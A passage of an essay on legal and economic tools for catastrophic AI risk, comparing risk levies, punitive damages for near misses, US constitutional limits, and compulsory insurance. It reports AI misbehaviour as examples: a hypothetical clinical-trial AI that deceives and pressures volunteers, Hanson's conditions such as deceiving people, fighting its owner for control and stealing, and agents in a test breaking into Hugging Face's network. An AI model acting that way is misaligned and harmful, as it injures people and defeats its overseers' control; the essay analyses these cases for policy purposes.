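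Halving the levy would also keep this system running, but it would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If the safeguard cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, its benefit to society would still exceed its cost, but the developer would save only about $2.6 billion by adopting it. The grant avoids this problem, although the state then has to estimate the system's benefits as well as its risks.

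A developer might also move to a country without a levy, and the country it left would then lose the tax revenue and perhaps some of the benefits.

### Could the state simply decide?

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and likes corrective taxes in general, but he told Filan that the state should tax misalignment rather than AI as a whole. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People in the field call the extra cost of building a safe system an "alignment tax", and Weil wants unsafe systems to face a larger "misalignment tax". A levy based on risk has this effect, unlike one based on size. Under the risk-based levy, the large developer pays $4.75 billion a year more if it leaves out a safeguard that costs $1 billion.

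Weil also argues that if the state could measure a model's risk well enough to tax it, it could simply decide whether to allow the model. He concedes that a tax might still be useful if the state is unsure about the model's benefits.

This concession matters because a system's benefits are often hard to see from outside. The state might know that the system causes $5.01 billion of expected harm a year with the safeguard, but not whether the system is worth $3 billion or $30 billion. Under a levy, the developer can use its own knowledge of the business to decide whether to run the system. Shavell makes the same point about taxes in general. To set a tax, the state needs to know only the expected harm, while a regulator also needs to know what precautions cost or what the activity is worth.

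A licence also gives a developer little reason to do better than the licence requires. Suppose the state allows systems with an annual risk of catastrophe of up to 0.05%. A developer that has reached that level gains almost nothing by reducing the risk to 0.01%. Under the levy, that reduction would save the large developer another $3.8 billion a year.

For extinction, though, a levy would work almost like a ban. At $10 million per life, the large developer would owe more than its entire $500 billion if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 160,000. If its system brought in $20 billion a year, the levy would force a shutdown at a risk of about 1 in 4 million. The developer would have a real choice only at lower risks, which nobody could reliably tell apart. At the higher risks people usually have in mind when they talk about extinction, the state might as well ban the system and avoid arguing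 about the rate.

Weil doubts that the state can estimate a system's risk before release. He thinks the state will have better evidence after the system has failed in some smaller way, so he would wait until then to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

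## Punitive damages after near misses

Suppose the large developer's system causes the $1 billion incident, and no catastrophe follows. Under ordinary liability, the developer pays its victims $1 billion and owes nothing for having risked $10 trillion in harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposed that courts also charge for that risk, through punitive damages. Since nobody can collect after the catastrophe, courts would charge the developer for its expected cost earlier, in a lawsuit over a smaller harm with a similar cause.

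Weil calls a case a near miss when the victims of an AI system can still recover their losses but the same fault might have led to a catastrophe. His usual example is a system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. Nobody told the system to lie, so the case shows that it was misaligned. It did fairly limited damage, but Weil doubts that the people who released it could have been sure beforehand that the damage would be limited. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do something much worse.

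In the numerical version Weil published in August 2024, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Although the catastrophe did not happen, the defendants pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, with $20 million going to each participant on top of compensation.

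### Each plaintiff's share

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which nobody could in practice collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of the compensatory damages. The formula gives the plaintiff the same share of N, adjusted by the last term.

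N measures the risk when the developer trained or released the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known. The developer will probably withdraw the system after an incident, so the remaining risk may be close to zero, and a jury that used this later figure would award almost nothing. To estimate N, Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route by which the system might cause a catastrophe, the chance that it could follow that route and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes gives a lower bound, since the evaluators will not think of every route.

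EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how closely the smaller harm and the catastrophe are linked. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If those precautions reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the harms that victims could collect damages for.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year for break-ins by its AI agents, with an elasticity of 1, and $10 million a year for bad tax advice, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If N is $9.5 billion a year, the formula adds about $792 in punitive damages to every dollar of compensation for a break-in, but only $158 to every dollar for bad tax advice. Without the elasticities, it would add $475 to every dollar for either harm. If the developer expected those rates to stay fixed, it could then save $4.75 billion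 a year in punitive damages by correcting its tax advice, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. With the elasticities, it would save about $1.6 billion that way and $7.9 billion by preventing break-ins.

Weil's clinical trial example does not quite follow his formula. CT is supposed to be the expected harm, but he divides by $10 million, the harm that occurred. The two are equal only if the harm was certain to happen. If it had one chance in ten of happening, CT would be $1 million and the participants should receive $20 billion in total instead of $2 billion. A developer that pays only one time in ten must pay ten times as much to have the same incentive. Weil also writes that a jury could find CT by working out the harm the system has actually done. That would be simpler, but it would make most awards too small.

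### A $475 billion award for a $1 billion incident

For the large developer, N is its uncovered expected harm of $9.5 billion a year. The $1 billion incident has a 2% annual probability, so CT is $20 million a year. There is only one kind of incident, so the elasticities cancel out. If a single victim suffers the whole loss, its punitive damages are

$9.5 billion × ($1 billion ÷ $20 million) = $475 billion.

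The developer owes $476 billion, including compensation, and is worth $500 billion, so it can barely pay. If the court counted the whole catastrophe in N, as Weil does in the clinical trial example, the punitive award alone would be $500 billion, and compensation would leave the developer $1 billion short.

A 2% chance of paying $475 billion costs the developer $9.5 billion a year on average, the same as the levy. The safeguard halves the chances of both an incident and a catastrophe, so it again saves the developer $5.01 billion a year, and the developer buys it. A court would have to estimate the risk only once every 50 years on average, instead of every year.

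But the developer would have to pay the whole sum at once, without insurance. That would leave it with only $24 billion, and therefore with little reason to worry about causing any larger harm later.

The punitive award against the small developer would be about $500 billion. After paying $1 billion in compensation, it would have $1 billion left.

If incidents were half as likely, each award would have to be twice as large, because the same expected harm would have to be collected from half as many cases:

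| Developer and annual chance of an incident | Punitive award | Amount it could pay | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 2% | $475 billion | $475 billion | $5.01 billion |
| Large, 1% | $950 billion | $499 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Small, 2% | $500 billion | $1 billion | $21 million |
| Small, 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $11 million |

At 1%, the large developer would still buy the $1 billion safeguard but would refuse one that cost $3 billion, although either would save society about $5 billion a year. If the chance of an incident fell below 0.3%, it would refuse the $1 billion safeguard too. The small developer would refuse the $1 billion safeguard in every case. Punitive damages were meant to make developers invest in safety even though they cannot pay for a catastrophe, but when near misses are rare, developers cannot pay the punitive damages either.

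Punitive damages also give small developers a bigger advantage over large ones. If the chance of an incident is 2%, the large developer can expect to pay $10.02 billion a year for running the system without the safeguard, and the small one $42 million. A levy would remove this advantage, but under punitive damages the small developer could run the system until the first incident bankrupted it.

Punitive damages also make it much more profitable to move assets out of victims' reach. If the large developer borrows $300 billion and pays the money to its shareholders, it has only $200 billion to lose. Its expected payments then fall from $10.02 billion a year to $4.2 billion. That saves it $5.82 billion a year, compared with $300 million under ordinary liability.

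### How many near misses are enough?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for a general audience, Weil acknowledges that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a developer could pay with insurance. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably can't deal with the most extreme risks.

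The large developer can only just pay, because it can expect 20 near misses for every catastrophe and 20 times its $500 billion is $10 trillion. By the same calculation, the small developer would need 5,000 near misses for every catastrophe, or five a year. Even then it could not pay, because the awards would total nearly $10 billion a year and the first one or two would ruin it. Weil's rule works only for a developer that can pay for its risk year after year.

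Weil told Filan that he needs a high probability that a dangerous system will cause at least one near miss before it causes a catastrophe. He does not need a thousand of them to occur. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and is almost certain to cause a near miss first. A near miss is then about 1,000 times as likely as a catastrophe, even if the developer withdraws the system after a single incident.

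Punitive damages could reduce risk even if they were never paid, because developers who expect them may take enough care to avoid most incidents. But the law would have to be clear beforehand, and judges can only announce a rule when a case reaches them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* warns that if AI advanced very quickly, the first cases might not get through the courts in time, so Weil would prefer legislation.

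He answers the objection by adding other remedies to punitive damages. He would require developers that could not pay to carry insurance. If near misses turned out to be unlikely, he would also consider requiring approval before release, as is done for drugs.

### An older argument for punitive damages

Proposals to raise damages when injurers often escape liability are older than Weil's. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the best-known case for doing so in 1998, in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*. They proposed setting damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay, so a factory that secretly dumps waste and gets caught one time in four should pay four times the harm when caught.

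Weil's award is calculated the same way. The large developer's system causes $9.52 billion of expected harm a year that the developer would not have to pay for under liability after a catastrophe: $9.5 billion from the catastrophe and $20 million from the smaller incidents. The chance of having to pay in a given year is 2%, so the award is $9.52 billion divided by 2%, or $476 billion.

But Polinsky and Shavell were thinking of harms that had happened and gone unpunished, such as the other three times the factory dumped waste. In Weil's proposal, most of the award is for a harm that has never happened, so a jury has no earlier victims to count. A factory may well be able to afford a fourfold award, whereas Weil's proposal multiplies damages for developers that are already too poor to pay for the harm he most wants to prevent.

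Weil admitted to Filan that courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, even though these economists are prominent and applying their argument would require much less of a jury. Weil suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages mainly as a way of expressing society's disapproval. On that view, it seems wrong to punish a firm for more than the harm it did if the firm was not even careless.

### Hanson's checklist

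The economist Robin Hanson suggested punitive damages for AI before Weil. His blog post *Foom Liability* deals with "foom", the idea that an AI system might improve itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Like Weil, he favours strict liability because it is hard to say how much care would be enough. He also expects many near misses for every extreme disaster. A system caught trying to hide its plans would be one such near miss.

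Hanson would set damages by a fixed rule:

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ.

H is the harm done, M is a minimum amount, and F is a number greater than 1. The law would fix M and F in advance. The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
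- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

A jury using this rule would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If M is negligible and F is 2.16, a $1 billion incident that met all eight conditions would cost the developer about $475 billion, roughly as much as under Weil's formula. An incident of the same size that met only five would cost $47 billion.

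Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that many of the conditions are matters of degree, since a system may be improving itself only slightly. With F at 2.16, each disputed condition changes the bill by a factor of more than two, so the jury would still have a lot of discretion. Weil also sees no good reason to weight all eight conditions equally.

Hanson's rule does not adjust the award for how common near misses are. If incidents become half as likely, Weil's formula doubles the award, while Hanson's rule leaves it unchanged and so collects half as much on average. Under Hanson's rule, a developer that prevented small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely would therefore pay less.

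As a compromise, Filan suggested that experts could work out a simple rule that roughly matches Weil's formula, and a legislature could write it into law. Weil liked the idea but did not think anyone could write such a rule yet.

### What American courts allow

Existing American law would not let a court make either award, because it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil expects even ordinary carelessness to be difficult to prove when nobody knows how to build a safe system. He notes that the economic argument does not depend on malice or recklessness, because compensation can be too low to deter a firm whether or not it was reckless.

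The requirement may be easier to meet than he fears. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it released a dangerous model and then told the court that it had no way to make the model safer. He reasons that this defence comes close to admitting that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead. But proving recklessness would make punitive damages available without allowing a jury to base them on the expected cost of a catastrophe.

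The Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man had bought a car as new without knowing it had been repainted. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found this grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how badly the defendant had behaved, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the penalties for similar misconduct.

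In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages above single digits would be constitutional. The Court has left room for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss, but lawyers often treat nine to one as the practical maximum.

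Weil's formula requires a ratio of 475 to one in the $10 trillion case. A nine-to-one cap would cut the punitive award from $475 billion to $9 billion, and the large developer's expected punitive damages from $9.5 billion a year to $180 million. The safeguard would then save the developer only $350 million a year, compared with $260 million under ordinary liability, so the developer would reject it. In Weil's clinical trial, where the ratio is 200 to one, the cap would reduce the award from $2 billion to $90 million.

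A third case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), raises a different problem. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they decide how badly the defendant behaved, but they may not add damages for that harm. Weil's formula does almost exactly this, since nearly all the victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

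Weil writes that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that did not happen. But *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) comes fairly close. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had succeeded. In *Williams*, however, the Court explained that the potential harm must be harm to the plaintiff. A hospital that lost $1 billion in a near miss could perhaps cite the further harm the system might have done to it, but not the rest of the $10 trillion.

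### Changing the law

Weil does not expect courts to remove these obstacles on their own. He thinks judges could not easily drop the recklessness requirement for AI without dropping it for every other kind of accident, but a state legislature could. He also hopes that a clear statute would satisfy the Supreme Court, because developers would know in advance what they might owe. That would address the Court's concern about fair notice, but it might not overcome the ban on punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

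Trout objects that the change would affect all of tort law. Weil thinks the effects elsewhere would be small, because regulations already displace much of tort law in other industries where catastrophes are possible. He also points out that criminal law punishes people for harm they tried but failed to do. Someone who injures a person while trying to kill them gets a longer sentence than someone who causes the same injuries without trying to kill. But attempted murder requires intent, and an AI developer normally doesn't intend to cause a catastrophe.

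State laws on tort have nearly always made it harder to sue. Weil hopes this will change if people become frightened enough of AI to consider banning or pausing it, since making developers pay for their risks would then look moderate.

A legislature might also decide that victims should not receive the whole award. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would otherwise each get 200 times what they had lost. The award deters the developer no matter who receives the money, and Weil suggests paying some of it into a fund for AI safety. Oregon had a similar rule at the time of the *Williams* case, when it took 60% of punitive damages for a crime victims' fund.

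However, splitting the award would encourage private settlements. If the state took 60% of the $475 billion award, the victim would keep $190 billion. The victim and the developer would then both be better off settling for any sum between $190 billion and $475 billion, which would leave the state with nothing. The developer would expect to pay less than the cost of the risk it had created. The legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a say in settlements.

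### Fewer incidents, same danger

Weil worries that developers might learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. If his formula worked perfectly, this would not reduce the total punitive damages they owe, because the award for each remaining incident would rise as incidents became rarer. But the award is limited to what the developer can pay.

Suppose the large developer buys monitoring software that cuts the annual chance of the $1 billion incident from 2% to 0.2% but does not reduce the chance of the catastrophe. The formula raises the punitive award from $475 billion to $4.75 trillion, of which the developer can pay only $499 billion. Its expected payments fall by $8.52 billion a year, although having fewer incidents saves society only $18 million a year. The safeguard would make a catastrophe less likely but save the developer only $5.01 billion a year, so the developer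 would rather buy the software.

Weil's answer is to give heavy weight to elasticity, so that punitive damages fall mainly on incidents that developers can best prevent with measures that also make a catastrophe less likely. This helps if a developer causes several kinds of incident, as in the example of break-ins and tax advice, but not if it causes only one kind, because EP and EA are then equal and cancel out, however weak the link with the catastrophe.

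Developers could also avoid learning about their own risks. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary liability already discourages companies from testing their products and publishing the results, because these may later help plaintiffs prove that the company knew of a danger. Such proof could expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation. Under Weil's proposal, an internal report that put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% could cost the large developer $475 billion. Weil would count what a developer should have known as well as what it knew, which makes ignorance a weaker defence. But if nobody ran a test, a court may struggle to work out what it would have found.

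### What if juries guess badly?

Trout expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil replies that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as they are not biased. A developer responds to the average award it expects, so awards that are too high should offset those that are too low.

This works only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose a jury in the $10 trillion case is equally likely to award half the correct amount ($237.5 billion) or one and a half times as much ($712.5 billion). The average award is still the correct $475 billion. But the large developer can pay no more than $499 billion, so it expects to pay about $368 billion after an incident. Its expected punitive damages fall from $9.5 billion a year to about $7.4 billion. Unbiased mistakes therefore weaken deterrence when a correct award would already take nearly everything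 the developer has.

Trout also suspects that developers would find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. If the large developer hired experts who persuaded a jury to halve its estimate of N, the developer would save $4.75 billion a year on average, almost as much as the safeguard would save it. Opposing experts would make this harder, and a plaintiff with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could afford to hire good ones.

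Weil prefers to wait for an incident because juries would then at least have seen how the system failed. The failure may show what the developer ought to have noticed beforehand, but N has to reflect the risk at the time of release, and Weil says that evaluators should not raise their estimates simply because an incident occurred.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles one of the near misses that Weil described to Filan two years earlier, in which a system takes over a server and harms some people before anyone shuts it down. Hugging Face was not part of the test, its losses are small enough for OpenAI to pay, and what the agents did would be a crime if a person did it. A system that can break into one company's network might be able to do much more damage elsewhere.

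OpenAI would have some good counterarguments. The agents were running in a test with reduced safety restrictions, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about the products OpenAI sells. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked much if it can show it had good reason to be confident that its system had only narrow goals. OpenAI could try to show that these agents had no goal beyond completing the test. N would also have to measure the risk of running that test, which could be much smaller than the risk of releasing the model to the public.

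Suppose, for illustration, that Hugging Face lost $10 million and that a jury put the chance of the test causing a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000. N is then $100 million. If a break-in of this kind was certain to happen, Hugging Face would receive $100 million in punitive damages. If the chance of one was one in ten, the award would be $1 billion. OpenAI could very probably pay either amount, so Weil's proposal might work much better here than in the $10 trillion case. But if the jury put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, the two awards would be $10 billion and $100 billion. Nothing about the break-in shows which estimate is right.

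Under existing law, Hugging Face would first have to sue for its own losses, and its chief executive's request for computing power suggests that a private deal is more likely than a trial. The public interest group's lawsuit would not normally lead to punitive damages, because the group is seeking an injunction.

If Hugging Face sued, it might have a reasonable chance of compensation, especially if courts adopted two changes that Ramakrishnan proposes. One would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime. The other would make it easier to recover purely financial losses from such behaviour, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. To get punitive damages, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI was reckless. The decision to relax the safety restrictions would support that claim, but OpenAI could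 point to its attempt to keep the agents inside the test environment.

Even if a jury found OpenAI reckless, a nine-to-one cap would limit punitive damages to $90 million on a $10 million loss. The award would be the same whether the test had carried a one-in-100,000 or a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. A similar break-in after July might be easier to call reckless, because OpenAI would already have seen its agents do this.

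## Compulsory liability insurance

Punitive damages have no further effect on a developer that is already too poor to pay them, so Weil would also require such developers to carry insurance. They would rarely buy enough by choice, because much of the premium would cover losses they could otherwise leave to their victims. When insurance is compulsory, a developer pays a premium every year whether or not an accident happens, instead of risking a future loss that could never exceed what it owns.

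Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law requires a $500,000 policy, the fair premium is $5,000. A precaution that lowers the probability of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves them an expected $100 without insurance, but $500 in premium with the policy.

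Insurance has this effect only if the law makes the developer liable. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025), legal researchers objected that the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* seemed to expect insurance to work without liability. If a law like the Illinois bill shielded a developer from claims over critical harms, an insurer would have nothing to pay for those harms and no reason to charge for covering them.

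### When the insurer can see the precautions, and when it cannot

Most of the statutes Shavell examined let firms count their own assets towards the requirement, so a firm needs insurance only for the shortfall. Suppose the developer worth $16 billion might cause the $100 billion accident, and the law requires its assets and insurance to add up to $100 billion. It has to buy about $85 billion of cover. The effect on its behaviour depends on whether the insurer can see how careful it is:

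| | No insurance | Insurer sees the precautions | Insurer cannot see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $300 million | $900 million | $270 million |
| Probability of the accident | 2.5% | 1% | 2.7% |
| Least a release must earn for the developer to go ahead | $700 million | $1.9 billion | $3 billion |

If the insurer can see the precautions, it lowers the premium as the developer takes more care. The developer then spends the ideal $900 million on precautions, as it would under a well-designed levy.

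If the insurer cannot see the developer's precautions, it has to charge about $2.3 billion whatever the developer does. Paying this leaves the developer with $13.7 billion to lose instead of $16 billion, so it takes slightly less care than it would without insurance. Shavell distinguishes this from ordinary moral hazard, in which a policy pays damages that the insured person could have afforded. Here an accident bankrupts the developer with or without the policy, and paying the premium is what weakens its incentive to take care.

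Compulsory insurance can still be useful in this case, because it makes the developer pay for the risk of each release. It deters the developer from making the release that earns $1.5 billion but costs society $1.3 billion more than it brings in, which the developer would make without insurance. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the developer is, the developer also gives up a release that earns $2.5 billion and would have been worth making with proper precautions. Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring insurance may do more harm than good.

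Shavell was also concerned that a mandate might exclude people who cannot afford the premium from activities worth more than the harm they risk. This is less of a problem for firms, which can borrow against their expected earnings. He therefore favours full compulsory cover for firms whose precautions insurers can observe, if the possible victims are outsiders. He thinks such requirements tend to do harm when a firm endangers only its customers, because they can already refuse to buy a dangerous product or pay less for it.

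He also mentions the opposite policy, a ban on liability insurance. A risk-averse firm that could not insure itself might take more care, but a ban would not make a risk-neutral developer pay for harm beyond its means.

### A $20 billion policy

Suppose the law requires each developer in the $10 trillion case to have $20 billion in combined assets and insurance, the sum in Trout's test. The small developer, worth $2 billion, must buy about $18 billion of cover. Its expected loss from the catastrophe rises from $2 million a year to $20 million, of which $18 million is premium. That is still only 0.2% of the $10 billion in expected harm.

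The large developer's payable value is already $500 billion, so it meets the requirement without buying a policy, and the mandate does not raise that value. If the law made it buy a $20 billion policy anyway, its payable value would rise to $520 billion.

The next table shows how much each developer would save by adopting the safeguard, which costs $1 billion a year and saves society $5.01 billion:

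| Yearly saving from the safeguard | No mandate | Insurer sees the safeguard | Insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $11 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Large developer, if it has to buy a policy | $260 million | $270 million | $250 million |

Neither developer adopts the safeguard in any of these cases. In the last column, the mandate makes matters worse, because the policy pays for the $1 billion incidents and the premium stays the same even if the developer prevents them. Requiring the developer to pay the first $1 billion of any loss would largely correct this.

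The safeguard would be worth buying only if a developer's assets and insurance totaled at least $1.98 trillion, more than the $1.1 trillion surplus of all American property and casualty insurers.

### When the insurer cannot pay

If an insurer could pay for the whole $10 trillion catastrophe, compulsory insurance would work as well as a levy. The fair premium for full cover would be about $10 billion a year, and an insurer that could observe whether a developer used the safeguard would halve the premium if it did.

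But an insurer with only $100 billion that sold this policy would be judgment-proof, just like its customer. It could lose no more than $100 billion in a catastrophe, so it could charge as little as $100 million a year for that part of the cover without expecting a loss. It would undercut any insurer that meant to pay in full, and the safeguard would take only $50 million off the price.

Governments try to ensure that insurers can pay claims by requiring them to hold enough capital. If a government enforced this rule strictly, no insurer could sell a $10 trillion policy. Requiring AI developers to buy one would then amount to banning the developers.

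### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Besides setting a price, an insurer can inspect its customers, refuse to cover the worst of them, and require particular precautions. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Scholars disagree about how often that happens.

The evidence from car insurance is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. American insurers paid for crash tests long before the federal government ran its own, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. But another study he cites found strong evidence that having car insurance made drivers less careful.

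The evidence on pollution is more relevant to catastrophes. Trout finds that insurance at best slightly reduces small, frequent pollution and sometimes increases it, but seems to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. An insurer that might have to pay a very large claim has more reason to check what its customer is doing.

An insurer can also save money without making anyone safer, by helping its customers avoid liability. Trout mentions insurers that cover employers against staff claims and mostly coach them on how not to be sued. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff draw a similar warning from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures. According to Trout's summary of their research, they found that insurers often hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a customer's security confidential.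 This makes the customer harder to sue but may keep the findings from people who could use them to prevent future attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Cyber insurers rely heavily on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. If AI insurers did the same, their premiums would work like a levy based on size, which affects how much a developer does but not how carefully. Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be very difficult, but he thinks even a crude premium would help, because competition probably leads developers to release too much too soon.

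Cyber insurers have had some success in demanding particular precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard, so that a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. These precautions were already known, though, whereas insurers cannot require a reliable method of preventing misalignment until somebody invents one.

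Cyber insurance has also been profitable. In 2017, two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims and related costs that year. They charged enough in total, but that does not mean they charged safer customers less. They also kept their losses down by excluding many of the worst attacks. CSIS says insurers now regulate AI in much the same way, by withdrawing cover instead of setting safety standards.

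### What nuclear insurers' inspections achieved

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American law has required nuclear operators to carry liability insurance since 1957, and a pool of insurers now called American Nuclear Insurers sells it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the pool employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants and make recommendations to the operators. Each plant receives a safety rating, and a bad rating adds a surcharge to its premium.

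The insurers' inspectors seem to have been able to tell safer plants from less safe ones, at least to some extent. Trout relies on a 2022 thesis by J. E. Gudgel, which found that their ratings correlated with reports by the federal nuclear regulator and with a mostly private safety index compiled by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. The correlation does not show that the surcharges made any plant safer, because the regulator and the institute were inspecting the same plants.

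The institute has considerable power over operators. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. Operators must also belong to the institute to join the industry's mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. But operators created both bodies only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, more than 20 years after insurance became compulsory. Fear of another accident and of tighter regulation may have motivated them more than the insurance requirement did.

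Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The regulator's 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' figure was closer. Part of the difference may reflect caution, since insurers usually add a margin for uncertainty, and the premium alone doesn't show how much of it is margin and how much is forecast.

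American Nuclear Insurers has never had to pay for a catastrophe beyond its policy limits. Its maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, adjusted for inflation. Its engineers inspect plants that change slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its main system several times a year.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout uses these examples to work out when insurers are most likely to reduce harm. They do this best when they have a few large customers, because inspecting a company costs about the same regardless of how much cover it buys. Industry insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers also need stable law, and preferably strict liability, because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. They struggle with deliberate misuse and with harm that appears decades later.

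He also prefers a single specialised insurer to a competitive market. If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results and undercut it. A mutual would be best, because its members pay for one another's accidents and so have a reason to watch one another.

This leads him to propose a mandate only for the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The insurer could not exclude these. A developer could not use a captive, an insurance company that it owns, because that would only move the risk to another part of the same group. Developers would be encouraged to set up a mutual, and if they refused, the government could force insurers to form a pool like the nuclear one.

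The cover would probably not exist without such a push. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with at most about 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from a law that increased demand for AI insurance. He has also argued for AI insurance with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The mutual he prefers, however, would belong to the developers.

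A $2 billion policy would give the insurer little reason to worry about a $10 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard would save it $1 million a year by halving a 0.1% annual chance of paying $2 billion. Trout's proposal therefore depends less on the price of risk than on the mutual's other effects. He hopes it would concentrate expertise in one place, pay for research that no developer would fund alone, and correct the overconfidence of founders who underestimate the danger. An insurer can correct overconfidence even at a rich developer, because the premium reflects the insurer's opinion of the risk instead of the founder's.

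If developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. The insurer would also have little interest in research that raised those standards. Trout sees this as another argument for strict liability.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability because of its cost to the people it is supposed to protect. Many victims already have health insurance, so if an AI system injures them, the developer's insurance pays for losses that their own policies also cover. Customers pay for both, because the developer raises its prices to cover its premiums. Even if strict liability prevented some accidents, customers would be worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was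 worth.

This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to people who use AI products. It is weaker for a catastrophe that hurts outsiders, many of whom would have no insurance for it and would not have benefited from the developer's lower prices. It therefore supports Trout's choice to leave small accidents out of the mandate.

### Insurers or paid verifiers?

Under several recent bills, private inspectors called independent verification organisations would check AI developers. A government would license these organisations, and developers would choose and pay them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares them to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The securities' issuers paid for the ratings and could switch agencies, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. Weil wants insurers to check developers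 instead, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk.

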